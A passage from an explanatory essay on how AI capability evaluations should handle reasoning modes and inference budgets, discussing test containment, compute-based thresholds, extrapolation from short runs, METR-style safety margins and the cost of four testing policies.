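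The best reply is to keep the reasoning and contain the test better. Avoiding long runs doesn't remove the model's ability, and a customer or attacker may be the first to find it. Containment may lower scores, because an agent without internet access can't download tools that a real attacker could use. Evaluators can reduce this loss by copying the likely tools into the test environment beforehand. UK AISI is building finer network controls for the same reason. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

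### Noam Brown's proposal

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, proposed changing safety frameworks as well as the tests. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, he argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety, especially as longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods turn more inference compute into better performance. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute and preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

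A framework could attach a budget to each threshold. For example, the threshold might be solving 60% of the cyber tasks at up to $1,000 per attempt. A model that solves 40% of them at $10 per attempt and 65% at $1,000 would cross it. The developer could then choose safeguards suited to people able to spend $1,000, who are fewer than those able to spend $10 but probably more determined.

The main difficulty is that the same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on how someone uses it. Forethought discusses this problem for rules based on training compute, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷. A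 rule that accounted for this would have to regulate dangerous uses as well as dangerous models, which Ord expects to be more complicated, with fewer clear lines. A capability threshold with an inference budget has some of the same problem, but less if the developer fixes the budget in advance instead of trying to track each customer's use.

Google's Gemini 3 has a mode called Deep Think that uses extra computation on hard questions. It is a useful test case for whether a developer that has already assessed an ordinary model owes the public a separate safety assessment of such a mode. Someone defending a single assessment could argue that more computation doesn't create a new model. Customers could already get some of the benefit by running the ordinary version many times and comparing the answers.

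A critic could reply that a mode anyone can switch on gives the extra capability to people who wouldn't have known how to get it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the earlier tests used nearly as much computation, or whether the developer trained the model further to make the mode work. Including realistic high-compute use in the original assessment, as Brown proposes, would resolve much of this disagreement, because the published curve would already cover the new mode. Without such a curve, the critic's argument seems stronger.

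### Projecting from cheaper runs

Brown's approach depends on knowing how a model performs at token budgets that may be too expensive to test. UK AISI suggests that evaluators may need to extrapolate performance at these budgets from shorter, cheaper runs. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 36% with 10 million, a gain of six points from one doubling. If the trend continues, three more doublings take it to 54% at 80 million tokens, just below a threshold of 60%.

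This projection could be too high or too low. The model may stop improving at 40% because it lacks a necessary skill, in which case the developer has worried about an ability the model doesn't have. Or the battery may contain many tasks that need at least 30 million tokens, as The Last Ones did for every model that completed it. The score could then jump well past 60% with no sign of this in the first 10 million tokens.

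Chance adds to the uncertainty even if the trend holds. The projected 54% is four times the score at 10 million tokens minus three times the score at 5 million, so it magnifies small errors in either score. Each score is based on 355 attempts, five at each of 71 tasks. If the evaluator uses separate runs for the two budgets and the attempts are independent, the 95% range around the projection is about 25 points either way. Reading both scores from the same runs narrows it to about ten points either way, but that range still includes the 60% threshold, so the projection can't show which side of it the model would be on.

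New techniques can also make an old curve irrelevant. Forethought observed in early 2025 that many ways of using inference compute reached plateaus that more compute could not overcome. Getting past them took research, which was moving quickly. A projection made with one scaffold is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do with the next one. Short runs can help a developer decide which long runs to fund, but the developer shouldn't use a projection to clear a model whose estimated score is near the threshold.

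### Safety margins for later elicitation

No test can include prompts and scaffolds that nobody has invented yet, but developers can allow for them with a safety margin. METR's protocol does this by adjusting the measured score for later elicitation and any planned increase in the model's scale before comparing the score with a threshold.

The score combines results from seven levels of task. Tasks at level 0 take a person 1 to 4 minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one before, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total, L. The model's horizon in hours is

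H = 4ᴸ / 60

Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 95%, 90%, 65%, 25%, 5% and 0% of tasks at the seven levels. L is 3.8, so H is about 3.2 hours, which is below the developer's threshold of four hours. Now suppose the developer expects better scaffolds to add ten percentage points at each of levels 3, 4 and 5 within a year. L rises to 4.1 and H to about 4.9 hours. This adjusted score is over the threshold, so the developer should apply the stronger safeguards now.

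Choosing the adjustment is hard. METR thinks that if a developer's team can't elicit much more from a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make the same gains easy. Past results also vary too much to give a reliable figure. METR's improvements to GPT-4's scaffold in 2024 added eight points, while Palisade's better setup took GPT-4o from 50% to 91% on a set of security puzzles. A margin based on METR's result would have been far too small for Palisade's.

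A developer that releases a model's weights should also leave a much larger margin than one that can retest a hosted model and add safeguards later.

METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very conservative bound. It said that a model with a measured horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer scales it up by another factor of four. Leading models are now far beyond an hour on METR's later, similar measure, so the bound applies only to much weaker models.

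Adding a safety margin to a score is a poor substitute for running the evaluation with reasoning on. If a developer tests with reasoning off and adds 15 points to be safe, the gain from a reasoning setting that customers can already use may take up most of the margin, leaving little for later improvements.

### Four policies for a battery

An evaluator who accepts the case for reasoning runs still has to decide how to fit them into a battery. The table compares four policies for an example battery of 71 tasks with five runs each. It assumes that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit costs $10, that smaller limits cost proportionally less, and that runs cost the same with reasoning on or off.

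| Policy | Runs | Cost per model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning always on | 355 at 50M tokens | $3,550 | Doesn't show how much reasoning adds |
| Reasoning on and off | 355 of each at 50M | $7,100 | Some models can't turn reasoning off |
| Several budgets | 355 each at 2.5M, 10M and 50M | About $4,440 | Harder to turn into one decision |
| Escalation near a threshold | 355 at 10M, then 355 at 50M if needed | $710 or $4,260 | Can miss abilities that appear only in long runs |

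Keeping reasoning always on is the simplest policy and avoids the most obvious under-elicitation. It is probably enough for short questions if the evaluator has checked which effort level works best. However, it produces only a single score, which gives little indication of whether a larger reasoning budget would have raised the score further.

Running every test with reasoning on and off costs the most in this example. The comparison is valuable to researchers and to developers who plan to monitor the model's reasoning, but it rarely changes a decision about a threshold, because that decision depends on the better score. Running only a sample of tasks with reasoning off would provide most of the information for much less money. Outside evaluators can't make this comparison for models such as Astra, whose provider rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

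Testing at several budgets suits agent tasks best. It shows whether the score is still rising as the budget grows and what an attacker with less money could do. An evaluator can save the extra $890 by taking the scores at smaller budgets from the 50-million-token runs, as long as the distortion from cutting long attempts short doesn't matter much.

Escalation is attractive when money or time is scarce. In the example, it costs less on average than always running the full test if fewer than 80% of models need the second stage. It also fits existing safety policies. METR found that these commit developers to assessing whether their models are approaching capability thresholds. METR's protocol includes a limited form of escalation, in which evaluators needn't use the full budget on the hardest tasks if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. METR would also like cheaper approximations of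 its tests, so that developers could reserve the full versions for the highest-stakes decisions.

The danger lies in deciding how close to the threshold a first-stage score must be to trigger escalation. If a model could go from 5% to 30% with a larger budget, as in UK AISI's illustration, and the threshold is 30%, then the evaluator has to escalate at 5%. Almost every capable model would qualify, which would eliminate most of the saving. A model that needs 30 million tokens to complete any of the hardest tasks might score zero on them in the first stage. For recall questions, where extra tokens add little, evaluators can safely set the trigger much closer to the threshold.

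For most batteries, a mixture is probably best. The evaluator would keep reasoning on for every test, run agent tasks once with a large budget and read off the scores at smaller ones, and use escalation only for the most expensive work, such as 100-million-token attempts and tuning the setup to the particular model. The evaluator should write down the trigger for that work before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer that hopes to release the model soon could easily decide that a score of 52% isn't very close to 60%.
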